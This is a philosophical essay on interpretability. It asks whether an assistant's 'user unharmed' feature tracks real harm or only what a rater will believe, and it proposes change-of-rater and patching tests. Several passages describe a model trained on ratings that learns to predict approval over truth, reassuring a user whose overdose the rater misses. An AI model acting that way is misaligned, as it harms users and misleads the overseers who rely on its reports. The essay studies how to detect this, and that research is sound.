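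Peter Schulte's objection uses an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's state represents potassium. This conflicts with Neander's view that perception represents surface properties such as size, shape and movement. She argues that a toad's eye can't have evolved to respond to nourishment because nothing in it is sensitive to nourishment. But in Schulte's example potassium causes the colour, so the eye is sensitive to potassium, if only indirectly.

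The potassium result would encourage anyone hoping to find a state concept. Harm is a hidden property that can be detected through typed words, and under Neander's rule, an internal state that responds to those words would be about the harm behind them. However, the rule depends on what purpose responding to the signs served. For the toad, that purpose is catching worms, but for an assistant trained on ratings, it could be predicting the rating.

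### Many routes to one state

Schulte's own solution starts from constancy mechanisms, which track a stable property while sensory input changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows. If the same brain state accompanies all these images, there is no reason to single out one of them as what the state represents, and the obvious candidate is the ball's size.

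Schulte requires that a state represent its most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. This rules out saying that the state represents a long list of alternative images. If several natural causes remain, he picks the most immediate, which in the potassium case is the colour.

Dretske gives a more general argument. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either puts its brain into the same state. The state is no more about the sight than about the sound, so it is about the snake. Dretske appeals to learning to rule out the possibility that the state represents "this sight or that sound". The rat may learn that a certain smell also signals a snake, and later learn other signs. The list of signs keeps changing, so the snake is the only thing the state could represent throughout.

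Garson thinks Dretske's solution is better. As far as he can tell, constancy mechanisms operate within one sense, which makes them a special case of Dretske's many routes, and Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. Schulte's naturalness requirement gets the right answer by stipulation, while Dretske observes that some animals can learn new signs. Garson also answers an objection that Dretske's argument leaves open, that at any given moment the rat's state represents the list of signs that holds at that moment. He replies that what a state represents depends on function. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning has added, and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to one particular list.

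Other philosophers doubt that learning solves the problem. Requiring learning also seems to rule out errors in innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

A network can easily meet the many-routes condition. The same feature might respond to a user's cheerful message, its Spanish translation and a table of normal liver enzymes, which would be good evidence that it doesn't represent a particular wording. Schulte's preference for the immediate cause would be less helpful, because "the user reports feeling well" is about as natural as "the user is well" and causally closer to the network.

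Learning new routes is harder to carry over to an assistant. Its weights usually stay fixed once people are using it, so lasting new routes come from training and depend on what training selects for. A smell is useful to the rat if it comes with real snakes, whereas in training on ratings, a sign is useful if it helps predict the label. A pharmacy record that the rater cannot see helps predict harm, but once the model has the transcript, the record doesn't help it predict the rater's judgement. A note that today's rater is a pharmacist does help predict the judgement, though it isn't evidence about the user's liver. An assistant trained on ratings could therefore keep adding routes indefinitely, as Dretske requires, with all of them leading to the rater's judgement.

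### Where the toad stops being a guide

The toad and the assistant differ in where the rival candidate sits. Using the report's letters for the state, the evidence and the judgement, the arrangements are

$$\text{worm} \to \text{retinal pattern} \to \text{cell}$$

$$U \to E \to F \quad\text{and}\quad E \to J.$$

The words on the screen lie between the user's health and the feature, just as the retinal pattern lies between the worm and the cell. The rater's judgement is outside that chain. It happens after the assistant has replied, and the model has to predict it just as it has to infer the user's health. A theory that favours more distant things over nearer ones can therefore eliminate the words as what the feature represents, but it leaves both U and J as candidates.

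A state can represent something that is neither its cause nor its effect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, borrow the example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm. Neither the reading nor the storm causes the other, but a fall in air pressure causes both. Similarly, a transcript could both activate the feature and lead the rater to a judgement.

It is then hard to choose between U and J using the solutions above. A user can sound fine in countless ways, so there are as many routes to the feature from J as from U. It is also unclear which is more natural. "No injury from following the advice, then or in the weeks afterwards" is not an especially simple condition, and "a typical reader would think this person is fine" may be no more complicated. Christiano and colleagues' penalty on complexity had the same problem.

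Neander's theory seems to do better, because it lets a perceptual state represent only things that can cause it, and a later judgement cannot cause earlier activity. But Ruth Millikan pointed out that if this rule applied to every state, no one could represent tomorrow. Neander's theory avoids that objection by covering only perception, so it does not exclude a forecast of how someone will rate a chat.

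Garson notes that redness and potassium are both properties of the same insect, so they don't differ in distance the way a worm and a retinal pattern do. The question is which of the two the toad's state represents. "Unharmed" and "apparently unharmed" can likewise both describe the same user, so a feature could be about the user and still be an appearance concept.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses an invented system, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human credit assessors. The bank tells Lucie that 550 represents how credit-worthy she is, and she asks what makes it mean that. The training fits equally well with 550 meaning the score an assessor would have given her. On either interpretation, the number is about Lucie and her finances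 rather than the characters she typed into a form.

### Looking at what the state is used for

Millikan treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, both of which can be parts of the same animal, and she starts from the consumer. For example, a frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by flicking out the tongue. On her account, the signal represents what had to be true on the past occasions when responding to it helped the frog's ancestors survive, which is that there was food in front of them. Retinal images and reflected light don't feed frogs, so the account can rule them out as what the signal represents without appealing to learning.

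Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the idea a general form. A state leads its consumer to behave in some way, and it represents the condition that ensures this behaviour achieves the consumer's end. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes for the sake of argument that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. The call still represents an eagle, because looking up helps only when there is one. The same reasoning applies to the predator that mostly meets droneflies, since keeping away benefits it only when the insect is a bee.

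Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, simple creatures whose predators, the snorf, hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red and makes them enjoy it. They climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, so the snorf miss them and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because their absence is what made climbing the hill beneficial. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would join a crowd of them to get near a red flag. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state represents red.

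Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf. Papineau replies that Pietroski has added to the story without saying so. If the state only keeps the kimu out of the valley, "no snorf here" is a reasonable reading. If it also helps the kimu find apples or avoid blood, no single benefit defines it, and the condition that makes all these activities succeed may well be that something is red.

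Suppose the strength of the medication assistant's feature determines how cautious the reply is. When the feature is weak, the assistant asks about other medicines and urges the user to call a doctor. When it is strong, the assistant wishes them a good night. If the assistant's goal is the user's health, that last reply succeeds when the user is in fact safe, and the feature represents U. If its goal is a high rating, the reply succeeds when the rater will think the user safe, and the feature represents J. Theories of use therefore can't determine which of the two concepts the feature represents until the assistant's goal is known.

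### A feature that training kept because it earned approval

Evolution sets the toad's goals, and training is the obvious counterpart for a model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because weights that reduce the loss persist much as traits that raise fitness do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while gradient descent is not, since both processes give a clear sense of a goal.

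Suppose that training on ratings strengthened the harm feature because replies guided by it scored well. They scored well when raters *believed* the user was unharmed, whether or not the raters were right. If a feature's function is whatever training kept it for, this feature's function is to track the raters' beliefs. Function-based theories then have the awkward implication that it is an appearance concept, even if it also matches the user's health in every chat anyone has checked.

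If the raters never erred in training, the training history may not favour reading the state as about the rating over reading it as about the user's health. Jerry Fodor made this point about a frog in a world where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Whenever the frog snaps at a fly, it also snaps at a small, dark, moving thing, so selection for snapping at flies is equally selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things. A defender of the awkward verdict that the state is about the rating can answer that the loss was calculated from the rating, not from the user's health.

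Another response is that selection favours whole chains of effects. In one example, an altered form of haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets antelopes graze on higher ground, which improves their diet and resistance to disease. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Papineau deals with such chains by picking out a part's most immediate effect, which he calls its specific function. The heart's specific function is to pump, and if the lungs fail to supply oxygen, the heart has still performed that function. Likewise, tracking harm could be the feature's specific function, with approval as a benefit further down the chain. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that representing the world can be an efficient means of predicting text.

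This response is less convincing when the training data contains systematic errors. With the 80 misjudged grateful users in the invented dataset, training would have favoured either a feature that differed from U in their chats or a second feature that corrected for the raters' habits. The harm feature stays intact in the second case, but we can't tell from the score alone which case occurred.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues more generally that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for reliable error, where a state is wrong in the same way every time. She counts this heavily against them. Objects could turn out to have no colours, for example, and our experience of colour would then be reliably wrong. A feature that stays strong for every grateful overdose might also be a state concept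 that is reliably wrong, so its consistency does not show that it is an appearance concept.

### What pretraining may have selected for

The most promising reply to the awkward verdict is that the feature may have formed during pretraining, before any training on ratings. Much pretraining text describes what happened to people. In a medical case report, a patient takes too much acetaminophen, feels well the next morning and has liver failure by the third day. A network that tracked only how the patient seemed that morning would predict the rest of the report badly. Pretraining therefore favors networks that represent harm nobody has noticed yet, and it does so without anyone rating the assistant's answers. If training on ratings later connects this feature to the assistant's replies, the feature could keep its original content.

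But functions can change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings and are no longer for flying, and some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines what a trait is for. On this view, enough training on ratings could turn a state concept into an appearance concept with no visible point at which it changed. The same pretraining text also contains many people who misjudge one another, so representing appearances is useful to a network too (a later section discusses whether language models represent both).

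Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests looking at how many different tasks a feature is used for. If the network also uses a harm feature to summarise medical notes, answer pharmacology questions and continue novels, then in most of its uses nobody is rating anyone's health. The condition that makes all of these uses succeed is much more likely to be harm than a rater's belief about harm. A feature that is active only while the assistant composes its own replies, and affects only how reassuring they sound, is more like the simple kimu. Researchers can investigate this by changing the feature and observing which tasks the network does worse on. The next section describes similar practical tests.

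Papineau also allows one state to have two functions. He imagines that people's inflated beliefs about their own social standing encourage them to be enterprising, a benefit that depends on the beliefs being false. Such a belief also has the ordinary function of guiding action, which depends on the belief being true, and he thinks this function determines what the belief represents. By this account, a feature could lead to approval by being wrong about grateful users and still represent their health, as long as it still had the function of guiding action.

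All these arguments rely on history, which makes their conclusions hard to check. Suppose two companies end up with identical networks by coincidence, but one network's harm feature came from medical texts and the other's came from ratings. On a historical theory, the two features could represent different things even though examining the networks would reveal no difference. Philosophers discuss an extreme version of this case called Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that comes into being by accident. Swampman has no history, so on standard function-based theories he has no thoughts. Many people take this as a reason to reject those theories. On Nicholas Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman's states can still acquire content once he starts learning from success and failure.

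The two networks will give the user with flu the same advice whichever theory is right. How a feature arose can be evidence of whether it follows the user's health when the rater's judgment differs from it, but to find out, developers will have to test the feature on such cases.

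## Which tests of sameness can tell the two concepts apart?

To say which concept a feature matches, a developer needs a rule for when two concepts count as one. The rule could compare the cases the concepts apply to, the conclusions they lead to, the inputs that activate them, or the behaviour that changes when someone alters them. It needs to be strict enough to separate U from J, but loose enough that a doctor and a patient can mean the same thing by "unharmed".

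### The same cases in training

The loosest rule says that concepts A and B are the same if they agree on every example in the training set T:

$$A(x) = B(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

An investigator needs only labelled examples to apply this rule. Developers apply it, often without saying so, when they name a probe "user unharmed" because it does well on a few hundred ordinary chats. But U and J agree on carefully cleaned data, so the rule cannot tell them apart.

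Friedl and colleagues give an example from programming, where "correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who never leaves the highways will do as well with it as with an accurate map.

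Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

### The same cases in every possible situation

A stricter rule requires A and B to agree in every possible situation, not only those in training. A single disagreement is enough to show that they differ. U and J disagree in the delayed overdose, so this rule correctly separates them. Nobody can apply the rule completely, because there are infinitely many situations and the investigator must know the truth in each. Invented chats help with the second problem, because the writer decides what the user swallowed.

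If two situations give a network exactly the same input, every feature has the same value in both. No feature could distinguish a user who takes a second product and never mentions it from one who doesn't take it, because both leave the same transcript. A useful test case therefore has to contain evidence that the model can use and the rater can't. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator sees every point in the scan but can't interpret them, while the drone computes the shapes of nearby objects from the same data.

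A model's ignorance can also make a state concept look like an appearance concept. If the assistant doesn't know that APAP means acetaminophen, even a state concept will stay strong throughout the overdose chat. The investigator should therefore check in a separate conversation that the model can identify the ingredient and add up the doses.

Even this rule can be too loose. "The user has no injury" and "a judge who is never mistaken would say that the user has no injury" have the same truth value in every possible situation, although only one of them mentions a judge. Whether they are the same thought depends on what a thought's content is. Chalmers mentions two views of propositions, that they are built out of concepts and that they are sets of possible worlds. The two sentences express different propositions on the first view and the same proposition on the second.

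### The same inferences

Another rule is that two concepts are the same if the model draws the same conclusions from both and reaches both from the same premises. The assistant might conclude from U that the user can work tomorrow, and from J that the chat will get a good rating. An investigator could apply the rule by artificially strengthening the feature and seeing which of these conclusions changes.

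Liver injury from an acetaminophen overdose is delayed, so after a double dose on Monday, it is better to ask whether the user can work on Friday than on Tuesday.

The larger problem is that each concept is evidence for the other. People who are fine usually look fine, so a model that represents U will also expect a good rating, and one that represents J will also expect the user at work. The difference appears only when the model has both pieces of information:

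$$P(\text{works Friday} \mid U, J) = P(\text{works Friday} \mid U).$$

Given whether the user was injured, the rater's opinion gives the model no further information about Friday. To check this inside a network, an investigator would have to set U and J separately, which requires finding them first.

The conclusions a model draws also depend on its other beliefs. A model that believed raters were never wrong would infer the same things from U and J, even if it represented them separately. Conversely, a doctor who hears that a patient is unharmed expects normal liver enzymes and a child who hears it does not, though they are surely talking about the same thing. Applying the rule therefore requires deciding which inferences belong to the concept and which belong to general knowledge, and the rule doesn't specify how.

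### The same causes

According to this rule, two concepts are the same if the same changes to the input activate them. To apply it, the investigator needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. The Tylenol experiment changed only the dose. One could also delete only the user's thanks. If the model knows the drugs, a feature that responds to the thanks but not to the doses is not a state concept.

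A feature that responds to the doses may still be an appearance concept, since almost any evidence of harm in a transcript could also lead a rater to judge that there was harm. But the choice of rater affects only the judgement.

### The same effects when someone alters the feature

The last rule compares what happens when an investigator changes the feature directly. A common method is to run the network on one input (the source), record the feature's activity, and paste it into a run on another input (the base). The investigator also writes a simple algorithm with a variable for the suspected concept and makes the same swap there. According to the strict condition in *Parasite Features* (2026), the network N and the algorithm A are equivalent if some set of neurons gives

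$$y_N^{s \to b} = y_A^{s \to b}$$

for every source *s* and base *b*, where *y* is the output after the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a matching network and algorithm as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

Two algorithms might describe the medication assistant, one that asks about other medicines when U is 0 and one that asks when J is 0. Suppose the base is a chat in which the user took the dose on the label, and the assistant says good night. The investigator pastes in the feature's activity from the delayed overdose. If the feature carries U, the assistant should now ask what else the user has taken. If it carries J, the assistant should still say good night, because a lay rater would approve of both chats. With the misread monologue as the source, the predictions are reversed. With the ambulance chat as the source, the assistant should reply cautiously under both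 algorithms, so an investigator who alters a feature still needs a case where U and J differ.

The method adds evidence that the network uses the feature. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, a system can share much information with a variable without having any state that represents it. Yetman adds that the use has to fit the content. In his example, soaking up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is not using it as a map. Similarly, pushing far enough along almost any direction in a network will change the reply. The change supports reading the feature as "harm" only if the assistant starts doing what harm would call for.

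Deleting a feature is often less informative than swapping it. One erasure method, Iterative Null Space Projection, repeatedly trains a linear probe for a property and removes the direction the probe found. The philosopher Harding argues that this method fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content (cited in Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). In the medication assistant's case, if the labels match both U and J, the method may remove either or both, and a change in the assistant's replies won't show which one it had been using.

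The investigator must also choose where in the network to look. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) argues that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment. An alignment assigns part of the network to each variable in the algorithm, with a rule for translating between their values. If the choice of alignment is too permissive, the test can become worthless, as the reinterpretation objection below explains.

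### Six situations, two of which change only the rater

The table gives the activity that each concept predicts in six situations, assuming that the assistant knows the drugs and that the prompt says who will rate the chat.

| Situation | State concept | Appearance concept |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the dose on the label and says thanks. A lay rater will read the chat. | Strong | Strong |
| The user reports a double dose, vomiting and an ambulance on its way. A lay rater will read the chat. | Weak | Weak |
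| The user says thanks after a double dose that only the abbreviation "APAP" gives away. A lay rater will read the chat. | Weak | Strong |
| The user pastes in a fictional monologue about pills and asks for a shorter version. A lay rater will read the chat. | Strong | Weak |
| The APAP chat, word for word. A pharmacist will read it. | Weak | Weak |
| The APAP chat, word for word. Nobody will rate it. | Weak | Strong, or no clear value |

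The label-dose and ambulance chats can't separate the two concepts, but a feature that misclassifies those chats probably represents neither concept. The APAP chat and the monologue separate U from J, but they also differ from the other chats in topic, tone and vocabulary, any of which might affect the feature. The last two situations avoid this problem by leaving the conversation unchanged.

In an earlier example, the assistant put the chance of harm at 90% and the chance that a lay rater would mark the chat "unharmed" at 95%. If a pharmacist rates the chat instead, the chance of an "unharmed" mark might drop to 5%. Changing the rater doesn't change the condition of the user's liver, so a state concept should stay at the level that goes with a 10% chance of being unharmed, while an appearance concept should fall steeply. The test therefore depends on how much the feature changes between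 raters. A developer who tested only the pharmacist version would have no reason to suspect an appearance concept, because it gives the correct answer there.

The version without a rater is harder to interpret, because an appearance concept can have a value even when nobody will rate the chat. If the network relies on a general idea of a typical reader, the feature will stay strong. If it predicts the rating that this particular chat will receive, the feature may take a middling value because there is no rating to predict. So a feature that changes when the rater is removed is probably not a state concept, but one that doesn't change could be either a state concept or an appearance concept.

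The description of the rater must also give the model no information about the user. If a clinic sends only its most worrying chats to pharmacists, the mention of a pharmacist is evidence of harm, and a genuine state concept should weaken. We can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the clinic assigns raters at random.

The word "pharmacist" might also lower the feature simply because it is associated with medical trouble. Comparing the APAP chat with the monologue tests this. An appearance concept should weaken when a pharmacist replaces the lay rater in the APAP chat, but strengthen when someone who knows that the user writes fiction replaces the lay rater in the monologue. A mere association with experts would push the feature in the same direction both times, and a state concept should hardly move in either chat.

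Even a careful prompt may not work if the model doesn't believe it. If raters scored every chat the model saw in training, it may treat "nobody will rate this" as just another phrase that turns up in rated chats.

A feature stuck at one value would pass the change-of-rater test, so that test has to be combined with the opposite one from the Alignment Research Center's contest, which keeps the appearance fixed and changes the reality.

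### Rivals that pass the tests

A feature that means "the user says so" would not change with the rater, because the user has said the same thing whoever reads the chat. It would therefore look like a state concept in that test. Only the APAP chat, where the user wrongly says all is well, would show that it isn't one. Other rival interpretations fit all six situations.

| What the feature might mean | Does it fit all six? | What would separate it from U |
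|---|---|---|
| The user says so | No | The APAP chat |
| The user is unharmed in ways a rater could detect, given a phone call and a blood test | Yes | An injury too slight for the blood test to show |
| An expert who knew all of present-day pharmacology would say so | Yes | A drug interaction that the model has worked out and nobody has published |
| A fully informed judge would say so | Yes | Nothing, if being fully informed includes knowing about the injury |

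The second of these comes closer to U the more we assume a rater "could" detect. A lay rater with only a transcript can detect very little. A phone call two weeks later would reveal much more, and a blood test more again. As the imagined rater gets better, the cases that separate the rival from U become rarer and harder to construct. In the end, the investigator would need a real injury that nobody, including the investigator, can detect. A prompt can describe such an injury, but the investigator can't confirm that it happened. The problem is worse for the vault, because a thief who has tampered with the camera may also have tampered with whatever instruments the owners would use to check it.

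The remaining gap would hardly matter for most medication advice, but in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, it might be exactly where the harm occurs.

By contrast, a feature that always agrees with a fully informed judge can't mislead anyone about the facts. But judges who know all the facts may still disagree about what counts as harm. Two of them could know everything about a user's night of nausea and differ on whether to call it an injury. A feature that tracks one judge's verdict would then depend on that judge's standards as well as on the user's body.

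### Why a finite number of tests is not enough

Suppose, unrealistically, that chats come in only 20 kinds, and that a feature is either strong or weak for each kind. There are then $2^{20}$ possible patterns. Testing six kinds leaves $2^{14}$, or 16,384, patterns that match U in every test, and only one of these is U itself. Testing each further kind halves that number. But real chats come in too many kinds to test them all, so other patterns always remain. One of them will be "whether the user is unharmed in the chats we tested, and whether a rater would think so in all the others".

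Few people would take that patchwork seriously, because we prefer simpler candidates. One way to express this preference is to give each candidate a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where *L* is the length in bits of its shortest description. The patchwork's description has to include U, J and the list of tested chats. If this makes it 40 bits longer than the description of U alone, the patchwork starts with about a trillionth of U's weight. We can then focus tests on rivals with short descriptions, because those with long ones start with negligible weight.

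A preference for simplicity does little against a rival that is nearly as simple as U, such as "nothing a blood test would show". Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. The relevant measure is how much it takes to specify the concept in terms of what the network already represents, not how short the word "unharmed" is in English. If the network's concepts are far from ours, as in the Game of Life example, a preference for simplicity could favour the appearance concept.

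### Can a reinterpretation make every answer true?

A more radical objection is that training or the investigator constructs the translation between English and the network, and can construct it so that the evaluator is always right. The investigator has so far asked whether a feature matches U or J, which treats the right translation as something to be discovered.

Suppose a lay rater says "unharmed" about the APAP chat. A dictionary could translate "unharmed" as whatever pattern in the network is present for every chat the rater approves of, including those in which a grateful user overdoses. This translation makes the rater's statement true, along with everything else the rater says. A reporter that used this dictionary would, in a sense, translate faithfully, but it would still give the same answers as a human simulator.

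Consistency among the rater's answers doesn't show that the dictionary is the intended one. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and a network with billions of parameters can support many unintended interpretations.

The relations between concepts aren't enough to tell the two apart either. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 colour codes paired with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the pairings, so that every code had the wrong name but the colours kept their relations to one another. The model did just as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The relations between the colours fitted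 the false names as well as the true ones, so the model could learn which set to use only from the 60 examples.

The usual reply is that a translation must fit the effects of altering the network as well as a list of answers. If a pattern really carries harm, copying its value from the overdose chat into a safe chat should make the assistant ask about medicines and should also affect its predictions about Friday. An arbitrary collection of patterns that happens to match the rater's answers will rarely have both effects. Philosophers have a related debate about how to interpret a stranger. As Chalmers explains, David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about a man called Karl before working out his beliefs, desires and meanings, while Donald Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour. An interpreter who knows the internal facts too has far more to fit, which rules out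 more of the strange interpretations.

However, the reply depends on how complicated the dictionary may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the dictionary's complexity, any algorithm can fit any network, even when the test swaps internal activity. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that the network can perform the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also concludes that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the dictionary is unconstrained.

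Sutter and colleagues also showed that they could find such dictionaries in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences in which one named person gives something to another. If Kristi gives a mango to Juana, the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible, non-linear dictionary, the results of swaps in the network matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. A simpler, linear dictionary came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

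By the same method, a determined investigator could find a "user unharmed" variable in an untrained medication assistant. The causal reply therefore works only if the dictionary is limited. Requiring it to be linear seems to exclude most such spurious variables, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear form, which a linear dictionary would miss. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers had already debated this question for probes, using controls for memorisation and measures of description length, but never settled it.

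The perfect dictionary the theorem describes requires complete information about the network and amounts to extreme overfitting, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a dictionary from limited data. But the dictionaries in the experiments did work on held-out sentences of the same type, so a convincing check would probably need chats quite unlike the ones used to build the dictionary.

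Even where the causal reply succeeds, it rules out only artificial translations. "The user is unharmed" and "the rater will think the user is unharmed" are both ordinary ideas that could sensibly drive an assistant's behaviour, and choosing between them requires a case where one is true and the other is false.

### States that depend partly on appearance

Some states consist partly in how things seem to someone. To feel reassured, for instance, a user has to think that things are all right, so a state concept of reassurance should respond to how things appear to the *user*, not to how the user appears to the rater.

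How reassured a user feels can easily differ from how reassured they seem. One user might write "thanks, that's a relief" out of politeness while still worried, and another might feel reassured but reply only "k". A rater would probably get both of them wrong. The change-of-rater test still works, because having a pharmacist read the transcript doesn't change how the user feels. Changing what the user sees, however, can change how they feel, so the state concept of reassurance should weaken if the assistant adds a frightening warning to its reply.

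The two concepts are harder to tell apart when the user is also the evaluator, as when ChatGPT's users give a thumbs up or thumbs down. An investigator can't replace the rater without also replacing the person whose feelings are being studied. But the feeling and the rating are still different. Someone may click the thumbs up while uneasy, or feel reassured and then leave an angry rating the next day after learning that the advice was wrong.

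A few states consist only of an evaluator's verdict. Whether a chat passed review, for example, depends entirely on what the reviewer decided, so there is no case in which the state and its appearance differ.

In the medication example, U covers only injury, but developers might reasonably want "unharmed" to cover distress as well. A feature that means roughly "the user is fine" could combine injury and distress in any proportion. Chats in which users are either calm and well or frightened and ill would not reveal the proportion, because injury and distress occur together in them. To find out whether the feature tracks injury, the investigator needs some users who are calm but injured, such as the grateful user whose liver is failing after a double dose, and others who are frightened but well, such as a user whom the assistant wrongly tells that she has poisoned herself.

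## Do language models represent both?

Predicting whether a rater will think someone was harmed may require a concept of harm. If so, any model with a concept of how a state of affairs appears also has a concept of that state, and developers only need to find it. Wilfrid Sellars similarly argues in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that the concept of looking green depends on the concept of being green.

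### The necktie shop

Sellars imagines a young man called John who sells neckties and has only ever seen things in ordinary light. He says "this is green" or "this is red", and the people around him agree. Then electric lighting arrives, and under the new lamps John offers a customer a tie he believes is green. The customer takes it outside, where both of them can see that it is blue. John first thinks the tie was green indoors and changed colour when it was taken outside. His friends tell him that ties don't change colour that way, so he learns to say "it looks green" under the lamps. He still feels inclined to say that the tie is green, but he no longer commits himself to it.

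To use "looks green" this way, John has to know what it would be for the tie to be green, and that he should check in daylight. Sellars concludes that nobody could learn "looks green" first and derive "is green" from it. This seems circular, because knowing which conditions are good for judging colours already involves recognising things and their properties, including colours. Sellars answers that people acquire these concepts together, after a long period of learning to respond to things without yet having any of the concepts.

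The thought "the rater believes the user is unharmed" contains "the user is unharmed" in much the same way. To have the whole thought, a model must be able to think about harm and about what could make a rater wrong. But a model can predict ratings without having that thought. A light meter in John's shop could predict which ties customers will call green without any concept of colour. A network could likewise learn that thanks lead to good ratings and ambulances to bad ones. Such a pattern tracks the rater's judgement, so it is an appearance concept, but Sellars's argument doesn't apply to it.

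A model may also have both concepts but apply only one. You can know that your neighbour believes her car is in the garage without knowing where the car is. Likewise, a model could work out what a rater will think of a chat without working out what happened to the user.

### A sponge that looks like a rock

Psychologists have studied when children learn to tell appearance from reality. Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, showed preschoolers a sponge that looked like a rock but felt like a sponge. They asked what it looked like and what it really was. Most children between four and five got both answers right, but most three-year-olds said that it was a sponge and looked like one.

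Three-year-olds also say that milk behind a red filter looks like milk, not fruit punch, as Moll and Tomasello (2011) recount in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*. But when asked about the liquid's colour, children tend to make the opposite mistake and say it really is red, much as John says the tie was green indoors. So children don't simply master reality first and appearance later.

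Flavell, Green and Flavell (1986) concluded from the seven studies in *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction* that many three-year-olds have little or no understanding of the distinction. These children failed the simplest tasks, and teaching did not help.

Deák (2006), in *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, blames the questions for children's failures on the standard appearance test. The adult asks two questions in a row with the same two options, and some preschoolers just repeat their first answer, even when nothing is deceptive. In one control test, an adult showed children a square of fur with a bell attached and asked whether it was made of fur or a bell, then whether it had fur or a bell. The children who gave the same answer twice also tended to fail the standard test. Control tests like this one shared up to 40% of their variance with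 the standard test after Deák controlled for age and verbal ability. In ordinary conversation, three-year-olds readily agree that one object is both a dog and a puppet.

Moll and Tomasello think three-year-olds understand more than Flavell claimed but still have a conceptual limitation. In their first study, 24 children saw pairs such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. They picked the right object 69% of the time when asked for the real chocolate, and 62% when asked for what only looked like chocolate (guessing would give 50%). In the second study, another 24 children saw the deceptive eraser and pointed to a chocolate bar or a plain eraser to show what it looked like and what it really was. They were right about its appearance 64% of the time, but about its identity only 34%. According to Moll and Tomasello, three-year-olds can adopt either perspective on an object but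 can't contrast the two.

Deák's explanation fits part of the second result. A child who always repeats her first answer gets one question in each pair right, or 50% overall, and the average of 64% and 34% is 49%. But the researchers varied which question came first, so children who answered the first question correctly and then repeated themselves would score about 50% on each. Since the two scores were far apart, something must also have drawn the children to the lookalike.

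A correct answer can be misleading too. In a false-belief test, a child has to say what someone who missed a change will think or do. Some psychologists argue that young children pass by using the simpler rule that people who can see something are right about it and people who can't see it are wrong. A child using this rule misjudges someone who saw everything, left the room and still remembers it. A language model could pass many false-belief tests with a similar rule, which is one reason to look inside the model.

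### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about the milk follows each version.

| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
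|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

The right-hand column consists of separating cases, so Zhu and colleagues could label truth and Noor's belief differently and train probes for each. The probes read attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. Probes for the truth were accurate on many heads in all but the earliest layers. Probes for the protagonist's belief were no better than chance on most heads, but scored above 80% on a group in the middle layers.

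That figure is higher than a linear probe could reach if a head represented only whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, as two separate directions. The probe can only take a weighted sum of the two, and no weights get all four combinations right. The best it can do is three out of four, or 75% if the combinations are equally common. So the best heads probably represent something closer to Noor's belief.

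Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activity in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

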